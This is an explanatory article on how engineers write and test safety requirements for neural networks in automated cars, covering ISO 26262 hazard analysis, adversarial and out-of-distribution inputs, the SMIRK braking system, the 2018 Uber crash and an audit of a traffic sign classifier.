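# Specifying requirements for automotive AI: explainability, adversarial inputs and unseen inputs

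## How neural networks drive cars and how carmakers write requirements

Automated driving systems steer, accelerate and brake a car with little or no help from a person. Most now rely on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Engineers traditionally design the other parts of a car, such as brakes and steering, from requirements. A requirement states what a system must do, or how well, precisely enough to be checked. A carmaker that uses a neural network to find pedestrians needs requirements for it too, but they are hard to write.

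How much a car depends on its neural network varies with its level of automation. The standards body SAE International numbers the levels from 0 to 5 in its document J3016, and *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a guide from BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, explains them. At level 0 the human does everything. At level 1 the car takes over either steering or speed in certain situations, and at level 2 it takes over both, but the person in the driving seat stays responsible for the rest. A level 3 car drives itself in certain situations but may prompt the human to take over. A level 4 car needs no human in those situations, and a level 5 car would need none anywhere. Level 4 cars already carry passengers. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities with driverless rides from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi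 company. An attentive driver may still brake when a level 2 system misses a pedestrian, but a level 4 car has no driver to do so.

Those "certain situations" are formally called the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that nobody can describe an ODD completely. Even on a motorway, which is about the simplest case, a cyclist may be riding illegally. Engineers still need a finite description to design against, so they limit what it includes and accept that the car will meet things they left out.

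### Two designs

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design, which is a chain of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and localisation works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. Perception finds the objects and the drivable road. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Several of these steps can use neural networks. A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into objects, signs, lanes or free space.

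Engineers can work on each module in such a chain separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit this design with clear technical objectives for each module and failures that people can more or less interpret. They also describe a weakness in the connections between modules. Engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner works from a simplified summary that omits part of what the sensors recorded.

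The newer design replaces the chain with one driving model, a network that maps sensor data to a planned path or straight to steering and pedal commands. Tesla made the switch in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that modules had been "so much easier to debug" but that human values in driving had proved very hard to write down as code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

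Few current systems are pure examples of either design. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how its parts are arranged. Engineers can keep separate modules and still train them together against the final driving result, as Waymo does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one module that quickly fuses sensor data into objects, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text) for odd scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead, and a decoder that uses both to produce the car's path. The modules pass each other learned codes that no person designed, along with compact lists of objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully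 Autonomous Miles* (2026). A component that checks during driving whether a network's input or output can be trusted is called a runtime monitor. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA similarly runs a classical safety stack in parallel with an end-to-end one. These are companies describing their own products, and the Understanding AI article suggests that the firms may differ less than either side wants to admit.

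People writing requirements need to know which of a design's outputs can be measured. A requirement such as "Report every pedestrian within 50 metres" suits a perception network, because engineers who know what was in the scene can check the network's list of pedestrians against it. A pure driving model outputs only a path, so if the path runs too close to a pedestrian, engineers cannot tell from the path alone whether the network failed to detect the person or got the distance wrong.

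### How a network learns

A neural network is a very long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, multiplies, adds and transforms them in successive layers, and produces other numbers, such as the coordinates of a box's corners and a score for "pedestrian". The multipliers are called weights. A large network has millions or billions of them, and before training they are usually random.

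Training needs labelled examples, for instance street images in which somebody has drawn a box around each pedestrian. A program feeds image xᵢ through the network f with its current weights w, compares the output with the label yᵢ, and computes an error ℓ. The average over all N examples is the quantity that training tries to make small:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

For every weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers L. It repeats the whole procedure until the error almost stops falling. When engineers train several modules together, the program works backwards from the final output to correct the weights in each module.

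For a driving model, the label can be what a human driver did at that moment. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this imitation stage and a second stage that commonly follows it. In the second stage, the model trains on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and receives rewards for wider safety margins and smoother driving. This stage is used because imitation produces a model that does well in common traffic but can struggle where human examples are sparse.

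The formula for L treats every example alike, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Safety engineering, however, weighs a failure by how often the situation arises and how severe the consequences may be. Missing a child in the car's path adds no more to L than a comparable miss on a distant pavement, unless the developers adjust the error or the mix of examples. The formula also covers only the N examples that the developers collected, so low error on them is evidence of how the network will perform on the road only as far as they resemble real driving conditions.

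Training a neural network produces a file of numbers, called weights. In early self-driving software, a programmer decided how to represent another vehicle, perhaps by its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, and a colleague could read that code and object to it. A trained network forms its own representation, a string of values whose meaning nobody assigned. Some of these values may track whether an object is a fire truck or a tree trunk, and others the position of a pedestrian's arms and legs. Each weight typically helps recognise many different things, and no line of the file contains a rule such as "brake for people" that a reviewer could check.

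Testers cannot try every possible image. For a colour image of one million pixels, with 256 brightness values in each of three channels, there are 256 to the power of three million possibilities, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list.

### From hazard to test

Carmakers' method of writing requirements works for brakes. The governing standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), prepared for the US road safety agency NHTSA, applies the standard's concept phase to an ordinary brake system with antilock, traction and stability control.

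They began with nine hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, including "insufficient vehicle deceleration". They then looked for specific ways the electronics could cause it. In one, the brake control module fails to raise hydraulic pressure even though another vehicle system, such as automatic emergency braking, has requested it.

Each hazard then gets a risk level, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Analysts imagine the failure in concrete driving situations, 201 of them in this study, and grade each situation on three scales: severity of the injuries (S0 to S3), exposure, or how common the situation is (E0 to E4), and controllability, or how well the people involved could still avoid harm (C0 to C3). A lookup table converts the grades into an ASIL. For the worst injuries, S3, it reads as follows, with QM meaning that ordinary quality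 management is enough:

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

Losing control of the car's deceleration while braking hard at medium speed in heavy traffic falls in the bottom right corner of the table. A hazard is rated by its worst situation, so this one gets ASIL D. The ratings involve judgement, and for another hazard, unintended propulsion, the analysts could not agree whether certain situations were C2 or C3. That choice changes the level in the table by one wherever exposure is above very low.

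A safety goal follows from the hazard and is a requirement on the whole vehicle. Becker and colleagues' fifth goal, rated ASIL D, is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions. According to *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), a safety goal also has a safe state and a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time a fault may last before it can cause the hazard.

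Functional safety requirements are specific enough for an engineer to build to. For example, if the interval for a lost braking request were 200 milliseconds (all the times here are invented), the control module might have to start raising pressure within 50 milliseconds of a valid request and detect a lost or corrupted request within 100, leaving time to reach the safe state. Becker and colleagues derived 198 functional safety requirements, though without these times, and divided them among the control module, the pedal assembly, the pressure and wheel speed sensors, the power supply and other parts. At a more detailed level, technical requirements are split into separate ones for software and hardware. Each inherits the highest ASIL among its parent requirements, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), unless two sufficiently independent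 elements can each meet the requirement, in which case the standard lets engineers assign lower levels. The level determines how rigorous the work must be, for example in testing and documentation.

To test each safety goal, Becker and colleagues pair driving scenarios with simulated faults. In the invented example, engineers would send the braking request, log when the pressure starts to rise, and repeat the run with the signal cut. A run would pass if the pressure started to rise at 48 milliseconds but fail if it started at 53.

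This is a good requirement partly because it specifies a number, which leaves nothing to argue about once everyone has agreed on it. It is also traceable. An engineer can follow links from it up to the hazard that justifies it and down to the component that must satisfy it. If somebody changes the pressure sensor, the links show which safety goals need another look. Carmakers can also test the requirement on equipment they already own. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) explains that the links ultimately lead to a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets every safety goal, with test results and analyses as evidence.

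ISO 26262 covers only part of what can go wrong. A car may brake too late because its camera system cannot cope with low sun, even though every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise without any fault, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It describes them as a sequence in which a triggering condition (the sun) activates a weakness in a component, the component gives a poor output, and the vehicle may behave dangerously. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI, and United Nations regulations govern vehicle approval in many countries.

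### One pedestrian detector

Suppose the perception network in a level 4 taxi, which draws boxes around pedestrians, misses a woman on a crossing one evening. If a brake controller had failed, engineers could have used the log to trace the fault to a component or a line of code. With the network, they have the image and the weights and can replay the calculation exactly, but no step in it is recognizable as a reason for the miss. The cause may have been her dark coat or a lamp post behind her. Adding more evening scenes to the training data may correct the error, but the engineers would not learn whether the coat could still cause a miss at noon.

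An attacker could also try to cause a miss on purpose, for example by computing a pattern that, when printed on a jacket, makes the network fail to detect the person wearing it. An input that someone has deliberately changed so that a network gives a wrong output is called an adversarial input. Traffic signs are the usual example. The BSI guide shows a stop sign that a small perturbation makes the network classify as a 100 km/h speed limit, and Abrecht and colleagues describe a patch in the scene that makes a detector miss a stop sign altogether. A good score on ordinary street images gives little assurance against such attacks, because the attacker looks for images on which the network fails.

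A network can also fail in good light, with nobody trying to fool it, when it receives an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data it learned from. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which dataset builders did not foresee and many detection datasets therefore lack. A network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, and a prediction module might then expect walking pace. Somebody low to the ground in a reclining wheelchair could get no box at all if the training images contained nobody like that. The wheelchair user may be crossing a dry street in daylight, in the middle of the district the company designed its taxi for, and so well inside the ODD.

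## Why safety goals do not break down into requirements on a network

The obvious requirement for the taxi's perception network is "detect all pedestrians", and suppliers do receive requirements like it. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) quotes an engineer whose customers wanted the system to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". Brake engineers would refine a goal this broad until every part had a numerical requirement. Refinement stops earlier for a perception network, because someone would eventually have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, the network's input.

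### From pedestrians to pixels

The word "pedestrian" needs to be defined first. It may or may not cover a person pushing a bicycle, a child in a pushchair or a road worker standing waist-deep in a manhole. A team can decide such cases one by one and write down its decisions. But Marko and colleagues ask when a list of relevant road users (cars, bikes, pedestrians, wheelchairs and so on) is complete enough, and they have no test for this.

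Even if the team finishes its list, the requirement must still state which arrays of brightness values contain a pedestrian. An engineer might start by requiring an upright outline with a head on top and two legs below. But a long coat hides the legs, an umbrella hides the head, and a parked car can hide everything below the chest. A rule loose enough to include these people also includes postboxes and road signs. Rules about pixel values work even less well. When the woman on the crossing takes one step, thousands of pixel values change although the right answer stays the same, and at 80 metres she may be only a few pixels wide.

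An indirect definition is possible in principle: an image contains a pedestrian if a pedestrian was in view when the camera took it. But nobody can apply this definition without already knowing what was in front of the camera, which is what the network is meant to determine. The definition also does not describe a property of the pixels. A photograph of a life-size poster could have exactly the same pixel values as a photograph of a real person, but only the photograph of the person would contain a pedestrian.

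So developers collect examples. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, observe that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot specify such tasks clearly. In the notation of the training formula, the developers' specification is N statements of the form "f(xᵢ; w) should equal yᵢ". Marko and colleagues call the training data an implicit specification of perception and see no clear way to restate it in a formal language. They consider networks that control the car easier to specify, since engineers can usually define good control mathematically, for example as a limit on the distance between the car and its planned path.

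### When the examples are the specification

Gaps are hard to find when the specification is a dataset. Someone reviewing brake requirements can check for one that covers a lost signal and see that it is missing. But nothing in a dataset shows that reclining wheelchairs are missing, so the reviewer has to think of them first.

The examples can also contradict each other. An engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the same type of object might be labelled differently from one image to the next, because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the instructions differently. The engineer's team considered this a bigger problem than bounding boxes whose edges were a pixel or two off. Contradictory labels do not stop training, whereas contradictory sentences in a requirements document can hold up a project until somebody resolves them.

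Reading the whole specification, the training set, is possible but does not help much. Hu and colleagues say a typical training set has more than 100,000 images. At two seconds each, one person could look through 100,000 images in about 56 hours. That person would learn which answers the developers wanted for those images, but not what the network does with any other image, which depends on its weights.

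An assessor also cannot trace a requirement such as "detect wheelchair users" to one part of the network, because the whole network is involved in meeting it. Adding a thousand images of wheelchair users and retraining can shift every weight, so the team then has to recheck how the network performs on everyone else.

Starting from a numerical safety goal does not help either. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) quotes an engineer whose top requirement might be no more than one collision in a billion hours. Suppose the taxi meets a pedestrian in its path once an hour, has her in view for three seconds and processes ten images a second (these figures are invented). The network then has 30 chances to detect her, and to meet the goal it can miss all 30 in no more than about one encounter in a billion.

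Suppose a safety goal allows a network to miss a pedestrian in all of 30 images with a probability of at most one in a billion. If the misses were independent, the network could miss her in half of all images, because one half to the power of 30 is about one in a billion. But if the misses share a cause, such as a dark coat, a network that misses her in one image misses her in all of them, so the permissible miss rate per image is one in a billion. The same goal therefore fits per-image limits that differ by a factor of 500 million. Real misses lie somewhere between these two cases, and engineers would have to know where before they could set a threshold. The looser limit would also be unsafe, because detecting her only in the last image would leave too little time to brake.

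### A hazard analysis of the network's weaknesses

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the carmakers' usual method to the weaknesses of neural networks. They ran two analyses side by side on a camera-based perception module in a car of at least level 3. One was the ISO 26262 hazard analysis that Becker and colleagues used on brakes. The other was the ISO/SAE 21434 threat analysis, which starts from what an attacker might compromise and rates each threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is. The table gives their results for generalization (how well a network copes with inputs unlike its training data), explainability and robustness. They also examined slow processing and physically implausible outputs.

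| Weakness | Hazard | Risk level in the threat analysis | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The network fails to detect objects in conditions it has not met, and the car collides | High | Detect and classify objects reliably in diverse and previously unseen scenarios |
| Explainability | Engineers cannot validate or debug the model, so failure modes stay hidden during operation | Medium | Make it possible to monitor and trace perception failures |
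| Robustness | Crafted inputs cause a misclassification, which leads to a crash or a missed detection | High | Make perception models robust against manipulation of sensor inputs or surroundings |

They rate a failure to generalize as a potentially fatal hazard. Failures of explainability and robustness both get C3, the worst grade for controllability, the first because the driver does not know that anything is wrong and the second because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. They regard poor explainability as indirectly hazardous, because it limits what engineers can validate and lets an attacker cause misclassifications that nobody can trace.

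None of these goals contains a measurable quantity. A safety goal doesn't always need one. The brake goal of preventing insufficient braking has no number either, but Becker and colleagues could break it down into requirements on named parts, which can take numbers. Pavlitska and colleagues move from goals to treatments, such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), adversarial training (training on manipulated images) and logging. A carmaker can check that its supplier carried out adversarial training, but it cannot use the goal to decide how many pedestrians the trained network may still miss under attack. "Previously unseen" is even harder to test, because scenarios stop being unseen once developers have tuned a network against them.

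Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data or a panel of experts. Another team might well rate the risks differently, but the goals would still lack a threshold.

### What engineers write instead

Habibullah and colleagues asked people who build perception systems how they deal with this. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, including product owners, machine learning engineers, a requirements engineer and a safety engineer. They coded the transcripts by theme. Breaking down requirements came up in all seven interviews, and 90 per cent of the participants discussed it. Heyn and colleagues analysed the same interviews to study data and labelling.

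One participant could take a requirement on a vehicle function and estimate roughly how accurate perception had to be. Working out how precise the labels had to be was harder, because that depends on how the software works inside. The developers had to translate the requirement again, and with so many translations "it is easy for things to get lost". A second participant rejected the top-down approach altogether, arguing that requirements cannot capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle. Others did not know what to measure. One wondered whether a recall of 100 per cent would be good enough with a precision of only 50 per cent. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that a network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real pedestrians, so this network would find every pedestrian, but half of its detections would be false.

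These engineers write scenarios and operational design domains (ODDs) instead of upfront requirements. A scenario describes a specific path and set of conditions for the vehicle, such as a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk, and one ODD contains many scenarios. A team starts with rough requirements, runs scenarios in simulation or on the road, watches what the system does and only then decides in detail what it should do. One participant compared this to test-driven development, in which programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. The ODD can emerge the same way. An interviewee told Heyn and colleagues that engineers add limitations to a function until all remaining triggering events are acceptable, and call those limitations the ODD.

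The approach is practical, but it weakens the tests as evidence. If engineers learn from a test what the correct behaviour is, they cannot use the same test to show that the behaviour is correct. The approach also produces no requirement for a scenario that nobody thinks of. One participant could not work out how to divide up scenarios with children in a way that would show whether the data covered enough variety.

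In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied what happens to requirements after they are written. From March to June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers from 13 companies and three research institutes. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that teams leave incomplete, inconsistent or out of date and must repair later at greater cost. One form, which they call semantic drift, arises when developers retrain a network or add an ability, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, while the requirements document still describes the earlier behaviour. Testing also falls behind, because the document contains no acceptance criterion for the new ability. A camera upgrade can have a similar effect if nobody updates the other requirements to reflect its new range and resolution.

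One engineer's main requirement for a new version was that any regression be "justified by an improvement somewhere else". This is a sensible way to choose between models, but a questionable safety requirement, because a version that misses more children could pass by missing fewer adults.

Both studies draw mainly on the Swedish industry. Their interviews are good evidence of what engineers find difficult, but they cannot show how often an outdated or missing requirement leads to a failure on the road.

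### Requirements on the data

If the training data are the specification, engineers can at least write requirements for the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) does this for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. It requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and turns each adjective into checkable statements. For example, the images must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. Every bounding box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would. A matrix links these statements to the requirements on the network, which restores some of the lost traceability.

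For the taxi, a requirement could specify 5,000 images of wheelchair users, 500 of them in reclining chairs, spread over day and evening, and a reviewer could count them. This would have closed the gap in the training data if someone had thought of reclining chairs. SMIRK's data requirements cover all types of pedestrian in its ODD, but in practice these were the eight figures in the simulator's catalogue, where all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

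Meeting a data requirement does not show what the network learned from the data, either. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study sets measurable requirements on image quality, such as sharpness, and said their effect on a network's performance is "not at all linear". The 5,000 images might halve the misses or barely change them, and the team would have to measure the output to find out.

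### Partial specifications

Nobody can define the correct output for every image, but some outputs are wrong for any image. A partial specification is a set of conditions that any correct detector must satisfy. SMIRK contains a small one, a "rule engine" that checks whether each detection is plausible before the car brakes. Its developers give the example that pedestrians do not fly. Pavlitska and colleagues propose similar checks to catch detections of pedestrians floating in mid-air.

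For the taxi, engineers could require the lower edge of a pedestrian's box to lie near the ground unless something hides her feet. They could also require that a pedestrian in one image still appear in the next, a tenth of a second later, unless something has moved in front of her. Other conditions compare the network's outputs for two versions of an image. If testers mirror the image, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions, and if they darken it slightly, the boxes should not move. These conditions, called metamorphic relations, are easy to check because nobody has to label the images first.

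These requirements are precise, and an engineer can trace each one to a hazard, but a detector that never reports anybody satisfies all of them. The network that missed the woman on the crossing would also pass, as long as it missed her in every image. The requirements are still useful for catching detections that flicker on and off or appear in impossible places. They need care, because a rule that pedestrians are at least a metre tall would remove some false detections but also correct detections of people lying in the road.

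### What a person can still see

Hu and colleagues use human vision as the missing standard. If people can still recognise what is in an image after it has been changed, the network should too. To check this, they need a measure of how much an image has changed and a limit at which people begin to fail to recognise what is in it.

For an original image x and an altered version x′, they define the visual change as

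Δᵥ(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and falls towards 0 as altering the image destroys information. A second measure, VSNR, determines whether people can notice the change.

They then state two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on images altered up to a limit (Δᵥ ≤ t_c) as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires consistency up to a separate limit, t_p: the network must give the same answer before and after the alteration at least as often as it does when the alteration is minimal. This second requirement needs no labels.

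The limits come from an experiment with about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, and collected five judgements per image. They sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's performance dropped significantly. The limits t_c and t_p were 0.84 and 0.91 for artificial frost, 0.98 and 0.94 for an out-of-focus blur, and both 0.48 for random shifts in colour.

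None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. ResNet50, a standard classifier, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, when the researchers added random noise. To pass, the loss plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less, and here the sum is about 1.5 points. A network that lost no accuracy would usually fail too, because the rule requires near-certainty that it did not get worse. Some failures were much clearer, such as one classifier's loss of 8 points under changes in contrast on a set of low-resolution images.

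A version for the taxi might require the network to find at least as large a share of pedestrians in frosted street images, up to a stated Δᵥ, as in clear ones. Few other requirements on networks include both a number and a reason for it. Carmakers would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and street scenes, since Hu and colleagues' limits hold only for one task, one kind of image and one kind of alteration. They would also need to reconsider Δᵥ, because it describes the image as a whole, and frost that leaves a street recognisable could still hide a pedestrian 30 pixels tall.

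The requirement is also only relative, so a network that misses one pedestrian in five in clear images may miss one in five in frost and still meet it. A limit on alterations also does not protect the wheelchair user, because she appears in a clear photograph. Engineers could extend the principle and require the network to find everyone whom a person would find in the same image. That is a reasonable aim, but it restates "detect all pedestrians" with human judgment as the standard, and engineers can check it only on images that somebody has already judged.

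### SMIRK, with every number filled in

Borg and colleagues went furthest in setting numerical requirements. SMIRK is a level 1 system for country roads, and its developers published its requirements, data and safety case. Its radar detects objects on a collision course. When the time to collision falls below four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a guard against out-of-distribution inputs and then a rule engine check the detection, and the car brakes if both accept it.

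The top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "If" addresses the hazard of a missed pedestrian and "only if" the hazard of braking for a ghost. From these, the team arrived at thresholds for the network. Engineers who had taken no part in its development tested it on 208,884 simulated images, with these results:

| Measured quantity | Threshold | Network alone | Network with guard |
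|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network easily met two further requirements, which were to estimate each pedestrian's position to within 50 centimetres and to process at least ten images a second.

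The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. Under the requirement, 99 per cent of five-image runs must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1 per cent may contain more. In the results, the team compares the measurement with 3 per cent instead. With its guard switched on, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit. An outsider can notice this because the requirement gives a number, which would be impossible if it only called for "reliable detection".

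The SMIRK team did not derive its thresholds from the hazards. It took 93 per cent from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, and then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. It drew on earlier research for the limits on misses and false detections. The four-second trigger has a firmer basis, because the team checked it against braking distances. Nobody calculated how many deaths or injuries would result from a 7 per cent miss rate.

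That would be difficult, because the rate is calculated per image, not per person. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car covers 50 metres in about 2.6 seconds and takes 26 images. A 7 per cent miss rate could mean that the network misses each pedestrian in one or two of those images, which is harmless, or that it detects 93 of every 100 pedestrians in every image and never detects the other seven. The rule about runs of five images is meant to limit consecutive misses, but it is also an average over everyone in the data.

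The guard shows how much an average can hide. SMIRK needed it because the network alone produced too many false detections, including some of pyramids that the testers had placed on the road. The guard is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the part of the image around a detection into 1,024 numbers and tries to rebuild that part from them. It was trained only on SMIRK's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the object and keeps rejecting it in every later image.

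With the guard on, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, and no geometric shape got through. Missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. Almost all the new misses were of adult men. Over all distances, misses of men rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 69,000 images, while misses of women rose from 74 to 87. The only man in this part of the data was a construction worker. The training data contained two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so the guard probably rejected him because he looked unlike them. The overall miss rate stayed below 7 per cent, and the team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Its log of known weaknesses lists partly hidden pedestrians and distant children but does not mention the construction worker.

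The team also kept the problem manageable by restricting SMIRK's ODD to a single-lane country road with no other traffic, an overhead sun and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, so people sitting or lying on the road are outside the specification. One requirement is still as open-ended as the team's original goal, since the network must perform as required in all situations it may encounter in the ODD.

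Meeting the requirements did not prevent every collision. In 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first possible image, but the car still hit two pedestrians. One ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second when it reached her.

The taxi's engineers could copy SMIRK's list of quantities and test those. But they would still have to find their own thresholds for a city at night, set them separately for groups such as construction workers and wheelchair users, and explain why each threshold is low enough.

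### A missing requirement in Arizona

A specification can also leave out a situation, and a good score against it then means little. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Marko and colleagues mention the crash as a failure of perception, in which the car did not detect the imminent collision with the bicycle until just before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, gave a fuller account in its 2019 report.

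According to the investigators, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop. The software then switched its label for her several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily into the car's path. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in that delay to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the investigators named this inattention as the probable cause.

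The changing labels were classification errors, which better training might have reduced. But the investigators also found that Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and they linked this to the software never labelling the victim as a pedestrian. Uber had no requirement to collect examples of such pedestrians, predict their paths or test whether the car stopped for them, so a network could have met all of Uber's written requirements and still failed to account for her.

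## Turning a requirement into a pass or fail test

Even with a requirement for people who cross outside a crosswalk, Uber's engineers would have needed a test criterion, which is the measured quantity and threshold that decide whether a network meets a requirement. In a German project, BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik drew up 50 requirements for AI in vehicles. They set test criteria for three of them and tried them out on a small example, a network that reads traffic signs. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial.

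### Auditing a traffic sign classifier

The team started from existing standards such as ISO 26262 and reworded whatever applied to AI. For example, the recommendation to test a system against worst-case errors became Requirement 7: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." Each requirement has a rating for every ASIL, up to "highly recommended". The three requirements in the trial have that top rating at all four levels, so an auditor knows to apply them but can't use the rating to decide how strict to be.

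The team compared ten uses of AI in cars and picked a traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the signs currently in force. Detecting road users matters more for safety but is more complex, and the team left it for later. The trial covered only the classifier, which receives a picture cropped around one sign and identifies the sign as one of 43 types. The team trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs.

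For each requirement, the auditor first chooses parameters and justifies them, then describes the procedure, and finally gives a verdict of pass or fail. Some procedures measure the network, and others examine documents, code and data. The trial gave these results:

| Requirement | Parameters chosen | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: performance within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90%, simulated heavy rain | About 79% on 2,580 images | Fail |
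| 7, second version | Accuracy above 90%, digital attack with a budget of 0.3 | About 21% | Fail |
| 30: training, test and evaluation data independent of each other | None needed | Documentation, code and the datasets | Pass |
| 33: the model's decisions explained | Decisions must depend on the sign's figure, colour and/or shape | Heat maps of 60 images per sign type | Pass |

### What the auditors were free to choose

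*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes a test as having four parts: a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference (knowledge of the right answer). In the rain test, the criterion is "above 90 per cent", the metric is accuracy, the scenario is heavy rain, and the reference is the labels. The auditors chose the first three themselves, and other reasonable choices could have reversed the result.

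They justified 90 per cent by saying that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistant with this accuracy is still reliable enough. They call the figure an example and want domain experts to justify the one used in a real audit. Requirement 7 does not rule out a threshold of 75 per cent, which the same network would have passed. A proper justification would have to consider the consequences of a mistake. A driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard can ignore it, but a car that sets its own speed from the sign may accelerate to 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

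The score of 79 per cent comes from a sample, so it has a sampling error. For a share p̂ measured on n independent images, the 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21/2,580) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The network's accuracy on pictures of this kind is therefore very likely between 77 and 81 per cent, well short of 90. The verdict is secure as long as "heavy rain" means the rain that this software draws.

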